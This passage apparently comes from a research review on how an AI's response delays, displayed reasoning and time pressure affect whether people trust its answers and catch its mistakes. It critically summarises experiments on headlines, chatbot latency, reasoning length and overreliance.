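The strong form of Gilbert's proposal, that people accept everything they understand, is also hard to reconcile with everyday experience. A reader who sees the claim that Sydney is in Norway doesn't seem to believe it even briefly, though a belief that lasts a fraction of a second might be impossible to notice. A weaker version is easier to defend. In this version, when people lack the time, attention or knowledge to check a claim, they will more often accept a false one than reject a true one. For someone using an AI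 assistant, this matters nearly as much as the strong form.

### Headlines judged twice

*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) tests the effect of thinking time more directly. About 600 people judged 16 real headlines from social media, half true and half false, with equal numbers favoring each main US party. They first had seven seconds to decide whether a headline accurately described a real event, while holding a pattern of five dots in memory. People in a pretest had taken seven seconds on average just to read a headline. Participants then saw the same headline again and gave a final answer, with no deadline and no dots to remember. Another group of about 400 judged each headline only once and took as long as they liked.

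With more time, people believed fewer of the false headlines, while their belief in the true ones hardly changed. Between the first answer and the second, the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third, and the odds of accepting a true one fell by about 2%. For example, if people had accepted 30% of the false headlines at first, they would accept about 23% after reflection. These figures assume that the researchers' statistical model used false headlines as the baseline, which fits the pattern they report.

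Extra time thus made people better at telling true from false, not just more suspicious. In the comparison with the group that answered only once, time pressure made people believe more false headlines, whichever party they favored. It had no effect on belief in true headlines, except to lower it for those that went against the reader's politics.

Participants more readily believed headlines that suited their politics, but Bago and colleagues found that this bias was about equally strong in quick and considered answers. This result also counts against the popular worry that more thought makes people more partisan, which is based on the theory that people use their reasoning skills mainly to defend their political side.

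When a headline went against a participant's politics, though, people who gave a quick answer and then reconsidered ended up slightly worse at telling true from false than people who had taken their time from the start. The same thing happened in an earlier test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines. A user who reacts to an AI's answer immediately and reconsiders later may therefore reach a slightly different judgment than if they had waited.

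The experiment can't isolate the effect of time. Participants made their first judgment under a deadline while doing a memory task, and by the second they had read the headline twice. Their judgments could have improved because they had time to reason, because their attention was free or because they saw the headline again. Combining a deadline with a distraction is realistic, since a person hearing a spoken answer while driving may face both, but a designer who only adds time shouldn't expect the full benefit. Headlines also differ from AI answers, because many false headlines describe events that a reader can recognize as unlikely, while a wrong drug dose may look as plausible as the right one.

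### Where the two-system picture fails

Psychologists often describe such results in terms of two kinds of thinking, one fast, automatic and intuitive, and the other slow and effortful. In the simplest version, fast thinking relies on cues such as ease to produce a first answer, which slow thinking then checks and sometimes corrects. This suggests that giving credulous AI users enough time for slow thinking would make them less credulous.

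The quick answer is often already right. Earlier experiments used the two-answer method on reasoning problems, with tight deadlines and distracting tasks to prevent slow thinking. People frequently gave the logically correct answer on the first try, with high confidence. Good reasoners also seem to stand out more for having good intuitions than for correcting bad ones. In the headline study, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at spotting false news even under time pressure, and their advantage grew when they had time to think.

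Slow thinking also doesn't reliably remove the influence of fluency. In experiments published in 2021, repetition had about the same effect on belief with and without time pressure, both for obscure statements and for those where most people knew the relevant facts. If fluency mattered only to fast judgments, time pressure should have made people more likely to believe repeated statements, as the researchers expected, because they had less chance to recall what they knew. These results don't contradict the headline study, since extra time may help people reject some false claims while leaving familiar claims with the same advantage over unfamiliar ones. But designers can't assume that giving people more time will make a fluent answer less convincing.

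People sometimes use extra time to defend what they already think. Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down without changing their scores or their confidence, and Meyer and colleagues raise the possibility that participants may have spent the extra seconds justifying their first answer. Some researchers also suspect that fluency makes people more confident in their judgments, and that this confidence stops them from looking for more information. If so, the users who most need to check a fluent wrong answer will be the least inclined to spend extra time doing so.

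Even people who are willing to reconsider their answers may not correct them. In two of the font experiments, 5,325 people answered the three math problems, learned that the tempting answers were wrong and had a chance to revise their own. Only 40% ended up with all three right. They had time, a clear warning and all the information they needed, which is more than most people have when they judge an AI's answer. Someone who asks an AI whether two medicines are safe together usually can't check the reply just by thinking about it longer. Extra time will help only if they use it to consult a package leaflet or a pharmacist.

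## Do people rate a slower chatbot's answers more highly, and are they right to?

Most research on how people interpret response time has used human speakers or imagined algorithms, but a few experiments have varied how long a chatbot takes to answer. In one of the most detailed, people rated slower answers as more thoughtful but didn't trust them more. In others, a delay helped, hurt or made no difference, depending partly on who was waiting and what the researchers asked them afterward. Whether people *should* think better of a slow answer depends on why it was slow.

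### Answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds

Tan and colleagues recruited 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each completed three short tasks with help from GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. About half got creation tasks, such as writing a slogan or filling a gap in an article. The rest got advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of becoming a full-time artist.

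Each participant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every answer to begin, while the screen showed only a pulsing cursor. After the last task, participants rated the assistant's answers as a whole on seven 7-point scales.

Thoughtfulness ratings averaged 5.76 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. Usefulness ratings averaged 6.19 at 2 seconds and 6.44 at 9 seconds, and the 20-second average didn't differ significantly from either. Latency had no detectable effect on the other five ratings: clarity, relevance, grasp of the task, trust in the information, and whether the answers met expectations.

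Latency didn't detectably change what people did, either. They sent new prompts, copied answers and pasted text at similar rates however long they had to wait. The type of task mattered more, and people sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks.

The differences in thoughtfulness and usefulness are small, about 0.3 standard deviations. Testing seven ratings also makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance. A simple correction would require a *p*-value below about .007 for each rating. Thoughtfulness (*p* = .007) is right at that threshold, and usefulness (*p* = .028) doesn't meet it. Tan and colleagues suggest that a wait of around 9 seconds may be a "sweet spot", but the evidence for this is mainly the usefulness ratings, the weaker of the two results.

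The trust result is uncertain for a different reason, which is that the experiment had about 80 people at each delay. This gave it only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, so it could have missed an effect on trust as large as the one on thoughtfulness. Trust ratings also averaged between 5.8 and 6.2 in every condition, which left limited room for them to rise.

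About 27% of the 2-second group said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds. The researchers asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. The most common answer, from 63 people, was that it made little or no difference. Another 43 took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and about 14% suspected a technical problem. Only five people, all in the 9-second groups, said they used the wait, for instance to reread the instructions.

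The researchers excluded 63 of the 309 people with usable logs because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. That rule allowed 0.4 seconds of extra delay in the 2-second group but 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so a slow internet connection could get someone excluded from the first group but not the second. The remaining groups may therefore not have been fully comparable. It's hard to see why this would make slow answers seem more thoughtful, but excluding a fifth of the sample this way weakens the random assignment.

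The experiment also didn't test delays shorter than 2 seconds. Tan and colleagues chose that minimum because language models rarely responded in under a second, and ordinary chatbots still take about 2 seconds. But some voice assistants now reply in under a second, and the results don't show whether people find near-instant answers even less thoughtful than 2-second ones.

### What the press reported

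Tan and colleagues suggested that developers might pace answers deliberately, but they didn't find that people trusted slower answers more. In his coverage of the study, *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"*, Elgan (2026) nonetheless told readers that the researchers wanted slow responses "to make people trust the answer more."

Participants wrote their own prompts to a live model, so they saw different text. WSN (2026), New York University's student newspaper, wrongly reported that the output was "identical" across conditions. The university's announcement, NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, may have encouraged this mistake by quoting Tan as saying that a pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful.

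Random assignment makes the answers equally good on average only if the delay doesn't change how people write their prompts. Twelve participants, seven of them in the 20-second groups, said the delay had changed how they used the assistant. One described putting as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid having to send another. Fuller prompts may well get better answers, in which case a little of the higher rating for slow answers would be justified. But twelve people are too few to explain much of the difference, and answers were rated about as thoughtful at 9 seconds as at 20.

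### Why other experiments disagree

Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, 202 students in a German laboratory used a chatbot to find a better phone plan. It followed the same script for everyone but replied either almost instantly (0.2 to 0.4 seconds) or after an average of 2.3 seconds. Students then rated its social presence, or how much it gave them a sense of warm, human contact. Those who had never used a chatbot rated the instant one 3.12 out of 7 and the delayed one 3.80. Students with chatbot experience instead preferred the instant one on this measure, rating it 4.25 and the delayed one 3.74. Average willingness to use the chatbot was almost the same at both speeds.

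The researchers' explanation was that novices expect a chatbot to reply at the pace of a person, while experienced users expect it to reply at once. Tan and colleagues' participants all used AI regularly, yet they rated slow answers as more thoughtful. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because users of language models are used to waiting a few seconds, whereas people who learned what to expect from scripted customer-service bots had little reason to expect any wait. The speeds tested also hardly overlap, since the "slow" chatbot in the German experiment was about as fast as the fastest one in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

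Age may matter too. Wang and Lo (2025), in *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience*, had 160 people in Taiwan chat with companion bots for five days. Four bots with different personalities, all built on OpenAI's GPT-3, answered every message, either quickly or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. (The abstract gives the quick response time as about 3 seconds, but the methods section gives it as 0.1 seconds.) Participants aged 18 to 23 rated their satisfaction 4.11 out of 7 with the quick bots and 3.29 with the slow ones. Those aged 56 to 81 rated theirs 3.89 with the quick bots and 4.20 with the slow ones.

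Wang and Lo's data don't establish their conclusion that older adults preferred delayed responses. The two age groups reacted differently to the delay, but the older group's gain of 0.31 points is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Older adults were also about equally willing to keep using the quick bots (4.73) and the slow ones (4.64). The evidence is much firmer that young adults disliked waiting up to a minute for a companion to reply.

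In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) measured trust directly. They showed 194 people a short video of someone asking a chatbot about astronomy. The chatbot's answers appeared either after about 0.3 seconds or after a delay that depended on their length, such as 3.9 seconds for a four-sentence answer. Some videos included a line explaining what the chatbot was doing. The table shows average trust on a 7-point scale.

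| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Instant answers | 5.58 | 6.04 |
| Delayed answers | 5.91 | 5.81 |

Overall, the delay made no significant difference to trust. Zhang and colleagues report that, without an explanation, people trusted delayed answers significantly more than instant ones (*p* = .044). But that value appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would give about .09, which isn't significant.

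The explanation raised trust in instant answers but not in delayed ones. The instant chatbot displayed a message that it was searching its knowledge base, and the delayed one that it was generating an answer with its latest AI model. Neither message was true, since the researchers had prepared all the answers in advance. People may find very fast answers suspicious unless they know the reason, or viewers may have had more faith in a knowledge base than in an AI model.

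An earlier thesis, *The Effect of Chatbots Response Latency on Users’ Trust*, found that dynamically delaying responses raised cognitive trust, roughly the belief that a system is competent and reliable. The delays had no significant effect on affective trust, which is more about emotional connection.

| Study | Faster condition | Slower condition | Main rating | Effect of slower answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
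| German phone-plan chatbot | 0.2–0.4 s | 2.3 s | Social presence | Higher for novices, lower for experienced users |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.3 s | about 4 s | Trust | No clear overall effect |
| Tan and colleagues | 2 s | 9 or 20 s | Thoughtfulness | Higher |
| Tan and colleagues | 2 s | 9 or 20 s | Trust | No detectable effect |
| Wang and Lo | 0.1 s or 3 s | 10–60 s | Satisfaction | Lower for young adults, unclear for older adults |

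How difficult people expect a task to be might explain some of these disagreements. A few seconds seems reasonable for a writing task, while a minute seems far too long for small talk. But none of these experiments compared easy questions with hard ones. The closest comparison was between creation and advice tasks, and the effect of latency didn't differ between them. The researchers also didn't ask participants how long they expected to wait.

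The results probably depend more on what each study asked people to rate. Thoughtfulness is a judgment about how an answer was produced, and a pause seems like evidence about that. Trust in the information is a judgment about the answer itself, and neither Tan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues found a clear overall effect on it. When Efendić and colleagues asked about accuracy, people rated slow algorithms slightly lower than fast ones. Satisfaction also reflects annoyance at waiting. A pause could therefore make a company's assistant seem more thoughtful without making people more likely to believe it.

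### Filling the wait

Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and a blank screen for that long would look like a crash. So chat interfaces often show a "thinking" label, a summary of the model's reasoning, or the reasoning itself as the model generates it. A label mostly reassures users that the system is still working. Visible reasoning also gives them something to check, although it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

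People seem to like watching text appear, even when no reasoning is shown. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses records of users' votes and later actions to compare answers that appear gradually with answers that appear all at once. It suggests that people might prefer gradual answers because they take the unfolding text as a sign of work, or just because it is easier to follow than a sudden block. Votes can't show which explanation is right, but both predict that slowing down text that already appears gradually won't make people like it more.

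A Taiwanese news article, *AI 聊天不只拚算力 模擬人類「打字停頓」滿意度翻倍* (林, 2026), appears to describe the same research and gives results from Compare IA, a French government platform for evaluating chatbots. Users favored the gradual answer in 57% of comparisons and the all-at-once answer in 29%. When the wait doubled, the chance of a follow-up question fell by about 1.3 percentage points. This small drop could mean either that people examined the answers less or that they lost interest in the conversation. The article also describes research from South Korea and the United States in which an animated "typing" indicator increased the chatbot's social presence and made people less impatient with delays.

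Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested displayed reasoning in a fact-checking task. Each of 68 participants saw answers to six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, with step-by-step reasoning. Some saw the reasoning together with the answer, while others saw it after a short delay or only when they clicked a button. The researchers planted a mistake in half of the explanations and ended some with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt.

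| What varied | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Reasoning shown at once | 89% |
| Reasoning shown after a delay | 95% |
| Reasoning shown on request | 88% |
| Correct reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |
| Sentence expressing certainty | 96% |
| No such sentence | 91% |
| Sentence expressing doubt | 84% |

The timing of the reasoning made no significant difference to acceptance or trust, while its correctness and the wording about certainty affected both. With only about 23 people per format, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of timing. The delay also came before the reasoning, not the answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people read a model's reasoning while waiting for its conclusion.

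Acceptance was 12 percentage points higher when the model expressed certainty than when it expressed doubt, even though this wording had nothing to do with whether the reasoning was sound. Designers of these displays therefore have reason to be careful with such wording. Participants said they used the reasoning to check the answers, and they did accept fewer answers when it was flawed, but that doesn't necessarily mean they judged the answers better. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast, so anyone who rejected the answer because of that mistake would have rejected a correct one.

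### Does a longer wait mean a better answer?

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the wait was artificial and therefore said nothing about the quality of the answer. In ordinary use, a wait can reflect real work by the model, but it can have other causes too. For a text model that finishes reasoning before it answers, the wait is roughly:

> wait = network delay + time in the server's queue + (reasoning tokens ÷ tokens per second)

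A model that generates 3,000 reasoning tokens at 100 tokens per second takes 30 seconds. If the server is busy and the model runs at half that speed, the same reasoning takes 60 seconds and the answer is no better. A user who sees only the total wait can't tell whether the server is busy or the model is doing more reasoning.

How much a model reasons is some indication of how good its answer is. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise have stopped. Its score on a competition math test rose from 50% to 57%. The slow models at the top of Artificial Analysis' text leaderboard fit this pattern, although they also differ from ordinary chat models in other ways.

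But when the same model answers many questions, its longer responses are more likely to be wrong. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found this in all four combinations of model and question set it examined. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found it on three sets of math problems, using several versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B. It also found that harder problems led to longer reasoning, so difficulty can cause both the long wait and the mistake. Outside math, *m2sv* (2026) tested whether models can match street photos to maps, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reasoned for longer on the examples that people found harder.

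Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because longer responses are also more often wrong when a model answers the *same* question several times. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small models answer each of 150 math problems ten times. On problems where a model gave both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. At 100 tokens per second, that would add nearly a minute to the wait.

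*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found the same pattern in ten reasoning models working on math and science questions, and it points to failed attempts as a cause. When the researchers removed failed attempts from reasoning that had led to wrong answers, accuracy rose substantially. So a failed attempt can mislead the model in its later steps as well as waste time.

Shorter reasoning isn't always more accurate, though. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) looked separately at questions that a model could solve easily, some of the time, or almost never. The length of the reasoning made little difference to accuracy on the easiest and hardest questions. On questions the model solved some of the time, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in a typical correct answer, or slightly shorter, and fell when it was much longer or much shorter.

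*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that shorter responses were more often right on the most difficult problems in a standard math test. This may not contradict the previous point, because the difficulty ratings come from the test itself. A given model may still solve a problem with the highest rating some of the time, and length matters most on problems like that.

### How both findings can be true

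Suppose half of someone's questions are easy and half are hard, and they can set an AI model to low or high reasoning effort. In this invented example, more reasoning can help even though the slowest answers are the least reliable.

| Setting | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 5 s, 90% right | 10 s, 30% right | 60% |
| High effort | 20 s, 96% right | 100 s, 60% right | 78% |

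High effort makes the model more accurate on both kinds of question. Yet at high effort, an answer that takes 20 seconds is right 96% of the time, while one that takes 100 seconds is right 60% of the time. The 100-second answer is still twice as likely to be right as a 10-second answer to the same question would have been.

Now suppose the user asks one of the hard questions many times at high effort. In half the runs, the model finds a good approach early, finishes in 80 seconds and is right 80% of the time. In the other half, it first tries an approach that fails, takes 120 seconds and is right 40% of the time. The runs still average 100 seconds and 60% accuracy. The slower runs are less accurate, but stopping them at 80 seconds might lower their accuracy further, because the model would have less time to recover.

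People are therefore often right to choose a slower model or setting for a hard question, but they shouldn't take an unusually long wait as a sign that a particular answer is good. If the model and setting haven't changed and the server isn't busy, a longer wait than usual is a reason to check the answer more carefully. The 43 people who took the delay as a sign of thinking might conclude nearly the opposite.

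How well a long wait indicates a hard question depends on the model. *m2sv* reports that training a smaller model on its task made the model more accurate but left its reasoning about equally long at every level of difficulty, so a long wait for that model would be a poor sign of difficulty. Reasoning length can also reflect things other than difficulty. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes experiments in which reasoning models took more steps to process information that went against common stereotypes than information that fit them.

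Most of these measurements also come from math and science questions, which have definite right answers, and several of the models were small. The people who considered slower answers more thoughtful were writing slogans and advising friends. It's much harder to measure whether longer reasoning improves a model's answers on tasks like those.

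## Does extra time help people catch an AI's mistakes?

A long wait is poor evidence that an answer is right, but it could still be useful if people spend it thinking. Whether that thinking helps them catch mistakes may depend on when they get the extra time.

Researchers have either made people wait for an AI's advice or shown it immediately and varied how long people had to decide. Suppose a nurse asks an AI what dose of a drug to give. If she waits 30 seconds for the reply, she can work out a dose herself and then compare it with the AI's. If the reply comes immediately and she has 30 seconds afterward, she can check its arithmetic or look at the patient's chart, but she has already seen the AI's number. People tend to stay too close to a number or answer they have just seen, a bias called anchoring.

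She may also spend either half-minute looking at her phone, or get bored and accept whatever arrives. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by her response time alone, so the useful experiments measure how much right and wrong advice people accept.

### Waiting for the advice

The main evidence that waiting helps comes from *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019). In experiments online and in person, separate groups of people got an algorithm's advice quickly or slowly. Park and colleagues found that people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the advice came slowly. They argue that a word processor should respond quickly, but that a slower response may be worthwhile when an algorithm helps decide whether to consider someone for parole. Their experiments used much simpler visual tasks.

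Participants seem to have become better at telling good algorithms from bad ones, since a change in general trust would not produce that pattern. They would have followed both kinds less if they had simply trusted slow algorithms less, as people did in Efendić and colleagues' studies, and both more if they had taken slowness as a sign of effort. The improvement was smaller for the bad algorithms, where it matters most for safety.

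Interviews with the in-person participants suggest how this happened. Park's (2020) thesis on the same experiments, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports that people often used the wait to think about the task and about how they and the algorithm each arrived at an estimate, and then compared the two. The interviews are weaker evidence than the choices, since people can easily flatter themselves when describing what they did while waiting. Their account still makes sense for a visual task, because anyone who can see the picture can form an estimate before the advice arrives. But in Tan and colleagues' chatbot experiment, hardly anyone reported using the wait. Those participants were mostly waiting for help with writing, so they had no answer to work out.

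*To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing, showed some participants the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the AI's suggestion appeared. The researchers expected people to form a hypothesis during the wait and then check whether the AI's explanation supported it.

Forming an answer early may protect people from bad advice, but their own answer may still be wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used short medical emergency cases in which participants could answer before or after an AI's recommendation appeared. When the recommendation was wrong, 29 early answers were right and stayed right, only 2 people switched to a wrong answer afterward, and 26 answers were already wrong before the recommendation appeared. Of the 12 people who first answered after seeing the wrong recommendation, 6 were right, about the same proportion as among those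 who answered earlier. These groups are small, and people chose when to answer.

Most research on language models hasn't measured whether extra time helps people catch mistakes. Tan and colleagues found no effect of delay on how often people copied text or sent prompts, but they didn't plant errors for people to catch. *Worth the Wait?* found no detectable net increase in votes for answers that took longer when users watched them being written, but a vote for one answer over another doesn't show whether the voter noticed a mistake in either. It is therefore still unclear whether Park and colleagues' result extends to a chatbot's paragraphs.

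### Ten seconds or twenty-five

One explanation of anchoring is that people start from the answer they were given and adjust it until it seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so people in a hurry should stop sooner and end up closer to the AI's answer. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures.

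The workers first practiced on 15 students and learned the correct answers. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction in view. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each one and couldn't move on early. The researchers had told them the AI was 85% accurate, but its predictions in this part were right for only 21 of the 36 students. The researchers had deliberately created eight of the errors by reversing correct predictions of medium difficulty, expecting that trained participants could spot the mistake.

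Participants rejected 48% of the AI's reversed (incorrect) predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. The estimated benefit was about one percentage point per extra second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, so 15 extra seconds might raise the share of these errors that people catch by anywhere from 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

By subtraction, the other 28 predictions included 21 right answers and 7 mistakes that the AI had made by itself. Participants rejected about 10% of the 28, or roughly three predictions each, however long they had. Even if every rejection was correct, they accepted at least four of the seven mistakes on average. Extra time had no visible effect on how often people caught the AI's own mistakes or rejected right answers. The errors it did help them catch were ones the researchers had picked because people could catch them.

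Rastogi and colleagues then asked how to divide up a limited amount of time. For a yes-or-no question, the accuracy of a person working with an AI is:

> accuracy = P(AI right) × P(accept, if right) + P(AI wrong) × P(reject, if wrong)

Extra time changes only how often the person accepts or rejects the AI's predictions. It is most useful when the AI is likely to be wrong, so a sensible policy would give people as much time as possible for the AI's least confident predictions and hurry them through the rest. The researchers proved that this policy is best if extra time never hurts on low-confidence predictions and never helps on high-confidence ones. For example, if there are equal numbers of both, allowing 25 seconds for low-confidence predictions and 10 for high-confidence ones averages 17.5 seconds per prediction.

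They tried this policy with 479 new participants, who could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked. The table shows how often each group was right overall, and how often it was right when the AI was both wrong and unsure.

| Group | Time per prediction | Right when the AI was wrong and unsure | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, same time for all | 17.5 s | 36.4% | 61.5% |
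| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 s | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 s | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| Same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 s | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Giving people 25 seconds for the uncertain predictions instead of 17.5 made almost no difference by itself. Overreliance on those errors was 62.5% with the extra time and 63.6% without it. It fell to 56.2% when people also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was high or low. The label may have produced all of this improvement, since no group saw it without the extra time.

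People who never saw the AI's prediction did far better on these cases than any group that saw it. They had 25 seconds, the same as the two groups whose time depended on the AI's confidence. This suggests that extra time after seeing the advice helps much less than thinking without it, at least when people know something the AI doesn't. However, the group without the prediction also lacked the AI's help on the cases it got right, and was no more accurate overall.

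The policy also reduced agreement with the AI's confident predictions, although the researchers had expected the short deadline to increase it. People who had only 10 seconds for these predictions agreed with 84% of them, compared with 88% in the group that had 17.5 seconds for every prediction. People rejected 14% of the confident predictions that were right. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending the longest on the AI's least confident predictions made people distrust it in general.

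### Timers and tumor cells

A deadline can also change which kind of help works best. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw its advice at the start, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer. The time pressure came from a countdown for the whole session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien.

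In the first experiment, 159 people worked both with and without the timers. The arrows below show how the averages changed when the timers appeared. People scored 1 for choosing the best medicine and 0.5 for choosing the inferior one.

| Help from the AI | Seconds per alien | Score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 → 41 | 0.58 → 0.59 | |
| Advice at the start | 48 → 39 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 51% → 56% |
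| Advice after a first answer | 65 → 56 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 37% → 42% |

The rise in overreliance on advice shown at the start wasn't statistically significant, but people who had worked with timers kept hurrying after the timers were removed, which made it harder to compare work with and without timers. So the researchers ran a second experiment with 316 people, each of whom worked only with timers or only without them. In this experiment, timers significantly increased overreliance on advice shown at the start (*p* = .008). Under time pressure, people who saw the advice at the start were also quicker and overrelied more than those who had to answer before seeing it.

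Yet both groups scored about equally well. Swaroop and colleagues didn't measure underreliance, but if one group accepted more bad advice and scored just as well, it probably accepted more good advice too. Their measure of overreliance is also broad. It includes accepting the inferior medicine, which would still have treated the alien and which a busy person might reasonably settle for.

Experts behave somewhat differently. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the same people judged the same images while they could see an AI's estimate. In both sessions, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

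The key threshold was 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells that one kind of DNA test requires. If a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample that is really below the threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert whose unaided estimate was on the right side of the threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, the expert moved from the wrong side to the right side with the AI's help. The harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition.

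The 7% rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report isn't an overreliance rate, because the 560 estimates it is based on include those for which the AI was right. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the 560, for instance, the 38 switches would be 27% of the cases in which it could mislead anyone. Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Nobody judged the images twice without it, so we can't know how often these experts would have changed their minds anyway.

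The researchers also suggest that time pressure made the harmful switches more severe. When experts followed the AI to the wrong side, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. But there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that experts relied on the AI more when they were rushed. On average, they moved their estimates about 49% of the way to the AI's without the countdown and 55% with it. For example, an expert who first estimated 15% and then saw an AI estimate of 35% would settle on 24.8% without the countdown and 26% with it, and the 26% is just over the threshold.

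In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a further analysis of the same data, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out that moving about halfway toward the AI's estimate is generally a rational way to use independent, well-intentioned advice, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Hurried experts with the AI thus did slightly better than unhurried experts working alone, although seeing the images a second time may have helped them a little.

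Earlier research on time pressure and automated advice is also mixed. In some experiments, hurried people relied on the advice more, and in others they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues cite work suggesting that whether pressure raises or lowers reliance depends on the task and on when the pressure begins during the decision.

### Cognitive surrender

People may fail to catch an AI's mistakes even without a deadline. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to using the AI as a tool within one's own reasoning. They gave people seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem and optional access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

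In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Those with access to it were 12 points more confident in their own answers on a 100-point scale, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. A third experiment had no time limit, but some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table covers only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

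| Condition | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 74.6% | 19.7% |
| 30 seconds | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| No bonus or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% |
| Bonus and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% |

The time limit hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers, but they followed fewer of its right ones. Some of these apparent rejections may be timeouts, which Shaw and Nave counted as wrong answers. The difference between the effects on right and wrong answers wasn't statistically significant (*p* = .10). Even without a deadline, people were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, accepting 80.3% of the right answers and 74.6% of the wrong ones.

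With the bonus and feedback, that difference grew to more than 34 points. People rejected more of the wrong answers and accepted more of the right ones, as you'd expect from better scrutiny. Shaw and Nave offered the bonus and feedback together, so it isn't clear which one mattered. The feedback may have helped mainly by showing people that the chatbot was unreliable, which users of a real assistant often have to learn from bad experience.

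"Surrender" may be too strong for some of these cases. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, so someone who followed it might have made the same mistake without it. Someone who checked carefully and missed the error also looks the same in the data as someone who didn't check. The clearest evidence of harm is the 14-point drop in accuracy when the chatbot was set to be wrong, because that comparison doesn't depend on who chose to consult it.

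### When a hurried person should follow the AI

People who can't tell which of an AI's answers are wrong should follow it whenever it is right more often than they would be on their own in the time available. A deadline makes people less accurate on their own, so a less accurate AI becomes worth following. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people without the chatbot's help solved 46.9% of the puzzles with unlimited time and 32.6% in 30 seconds. Following a chatbot that is right half the time would improve their accuracy by about 3 percentage points with unlimited time and about 17 with the 30-second limit.

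Under the deadline, frequent chatbot users did better than people who used it once or never, solving about 42% of the puzzles compared with 34%, averaged across those the chatbot got right and those it got wrong. Without a deadline, frequent users solved about 50% and the others about 52%. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain part of this, but the pattern fits the idea that a mediocre assistant becomes more useful as time gets shorter.

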